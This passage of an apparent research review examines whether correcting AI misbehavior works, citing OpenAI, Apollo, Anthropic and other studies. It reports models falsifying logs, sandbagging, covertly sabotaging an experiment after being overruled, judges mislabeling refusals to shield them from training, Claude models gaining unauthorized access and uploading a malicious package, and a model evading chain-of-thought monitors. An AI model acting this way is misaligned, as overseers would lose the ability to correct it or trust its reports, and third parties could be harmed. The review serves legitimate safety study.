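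OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a broader habit, reasoning about graders or monitors that are not part of the scenario. The post compares a late stage of o3's capability training with the released model, which had also been through safety training:

| Test | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
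| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% to 58.3% | – |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test of ability | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

OpenAI writes that it can't yet tell whether the large apparent improvement in the first row means the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In the last row, both problems became more common, but the comparison can't separate the effect of safety training from other changes made before release.

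According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The decline could mean that the newer model suspects tests less often, or that it is less likely to say so when it does.

OpenAI's post also describes how repeated correction could favor models that behave well only under observation. Developers turn misbehavior they catch after release into new tests, and then improve the model's scores on those tests. Misbehavior that appears only when the model believes nobody is monitoring it is less likely to be caught and made into a test, so it may survive. This selection effect is plausible, but the post doesn't measure it.

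### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test more directly whether good behavior depends on the grader by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of Apollo and OpenAI. They took a version of o3 from before its safety training and fine-tuned two copies on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders that reward finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

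Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in capability training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in capability training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The comparison needs two copies because documents about honesty may make a model more honest whatever their claims about graders. In the early version, both copies broke fewer promises than the model did before it was given any documents. Comparing the copies with each other removes most of this effect.

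The method also gave sensible results on models with a known fault. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and each sided most with the party it had been trained to please. In one test of coding style, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack rewards shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

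*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives one piece of preliminary evidence for its hypothesis that correction works less well on reward-seeking models. In the 2025 anti-scheming work, training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

But Højmark and colleagues measured versions of o3 without safety training and deliberately gave them false beliefs. Some models also recognized that the choice between a grader and a user was a test, and one picked the user because it expected graders to reward that. Even this method can therefore underestimate the problem.

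### New failures found by searching

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures that earlier tests had not covered. They invented situations in which an AI agent could do serious harm, used an automated auditor to simulate them, and revised them until models clearly misbehaved. In these simulations, models secretly changed code, helped a company founder hide a payment from investors, mislabeled data, and coached an employee to leak confidential information.

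In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company, and its managers have overruled its objection to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, in one case disabling the experiment and then reporting that it had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 took one covert action, an unauthorized backup, in 20 runs. The other ten models took none in 200 runs, but many interfered openly, for example by pausing the experiment without permission and telling the team.

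These findings are new, but they don't show that earlier corrections caused misbehavior to take new forms. Most of the covert sabotage came from a Google model, which Anthropic's corrections to Claude could not have affected. The five Claude models in the comparison interfered openly in roughly 40% of their runs but never covertly.

Lynch and colleagues also didn't run the scenario on the uncorrected versions of the models, so the open interference may be old behavior that nobody had looked for.

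Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version that would provoke the behavior. With only 20 runs per model, a model that covertly sabotaged the experiment 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of showing no covert sabotage.

Recognizing a test doesn't always improve behavior. In 12 of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation, and it covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those. It did the same in four of the eight runs without such a remark.

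### Judges that know how developers will use their verdicts

Lynch and colleagues also found a weakness in automated judges that could make a correction look better than it is. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether the model had complied. In the standard version, they told the judges that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way.

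Acting as a judge, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly labeled the refusals "compliant" in 85.6% of its verdicts. When the instructions said that developers would train against "compliant" transcripts instead, its error rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Some judges acknowledged the refusal in their written reasoning but objected to training it away.

A judge like this would miss some failures because developers planned to correct them, even if the model being corrected had not learned to hide its failures. A developer who relied on the judge's verdicts could conclude that the model had improved when the judge was only reporting fewer failures.

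The transcripts were chosen to involve values that Claude models tend to defend, so the result may not extend to ordinary misbehavior. Judges from other companies had error rates of 1.1% to 14.4% in the standard version, but Lynch and colleagues had not searched as hard for values that those models defend. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model then gave no usable label in about three quarters of cases, which at least shows the developer that something is wrong.

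### Correcting ten failures automatically

The most favorable evidence for correction comes from small open models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop corrections for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and invented claims. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip.

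The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would get 0.5, because it had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents maximized the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third, its overall score was zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing a failure in only some of the tests.

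Chen and colleagues hid one additional benchmark for each failure from the agents. The highest-scoring method improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Models also misbehaved less in longer conversations with an automated auditor for almost every failure, and the improvements carried over when the methods were applied to larger models. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalize, which agrees with Anthropic's experience with the blackmail tests.

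Some hidden benchmarks were more demanding than others. The hidden test for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in material it reads, used a different format that had the model use tools. The hidden test for power seeking used unfamiliar games from the same collection as the training benchmarks. The audits are stronger evidence because they used new situations and the researchers did not select methods by their audit scores. But one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both ran and judged the audits, so failures it tends to overlook would not appear in the results.

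Scores for following precise instructions fell after the corrections for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each of those five drops was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the check on general ability.

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that varied training can reduce known failures well beyond the tests it uses, at least before any further training. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and their models had no continuing incentive to fail, unlike Cundy and Gleave's.

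In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same audit, so the score is not a held-out result. The researchers rejected any data that made the model more aware of being tested, a useful precaution that most of the other corrections described here lacked.

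### Incidents that the audits did not predict

Even broad testing can miss serious failures. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

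Anthropic identified two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing the task, which the company calls biased reasoning, and they were reckless about possible harm. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier models, but its audits before release did not show that they could be this severe.

Anthropic says it missed the warning because it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Critics of correction would predict that a known fault would return in a more serious form after clean audits, as this one did, but Anthropic's explanation is simpler. The company's search of the training data found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as they went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it directly.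 The assessment gives no evidence that earlier corrections caused the incidents, though it can't rule this out.

Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a new held-out test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was a simulation, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

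The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and when Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads written reasoning, those statements caused the monitor to classify the behavior as causing no real harm. A separate system that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

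### Written reasoning that reveals less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors.

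OpenAI calls Astra better aligned partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flags came from a monitor that relied on written reasoning, the reduction would be hard to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80. Astra would get 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80%, but also if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40%. OpenAI also cites other alignment tests that favor Astra. OpenAI (2026) updated some of the tests in Astra's system card on September 22, so scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

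The loss of monitorability in OpenAI's Astra model reverses an encouraging trend. OpenAI had earlier reported that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, didn't appear to do much damage to chain-of-thought monitorability. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this limitation as a safeguard. According to Forkast, the score for controlling chains of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

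OpenAI's overview doesn't attribute this decrease to training against detected failures or to anything else. Forkast connects the less legible reasoning with Astra's design, which uses a technique called recurrent depth. If the design is responsible, the reasoning could have become less informative without any training against a monitor.

Training can also affect written reasoning when the systems that assign rewards can read it. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally given these systems access to the reasoning in some of the training for its recent models. It concluded that the evidence did not show damage to monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review by Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI doesn't say in its overview whether any such accident affected Astra.
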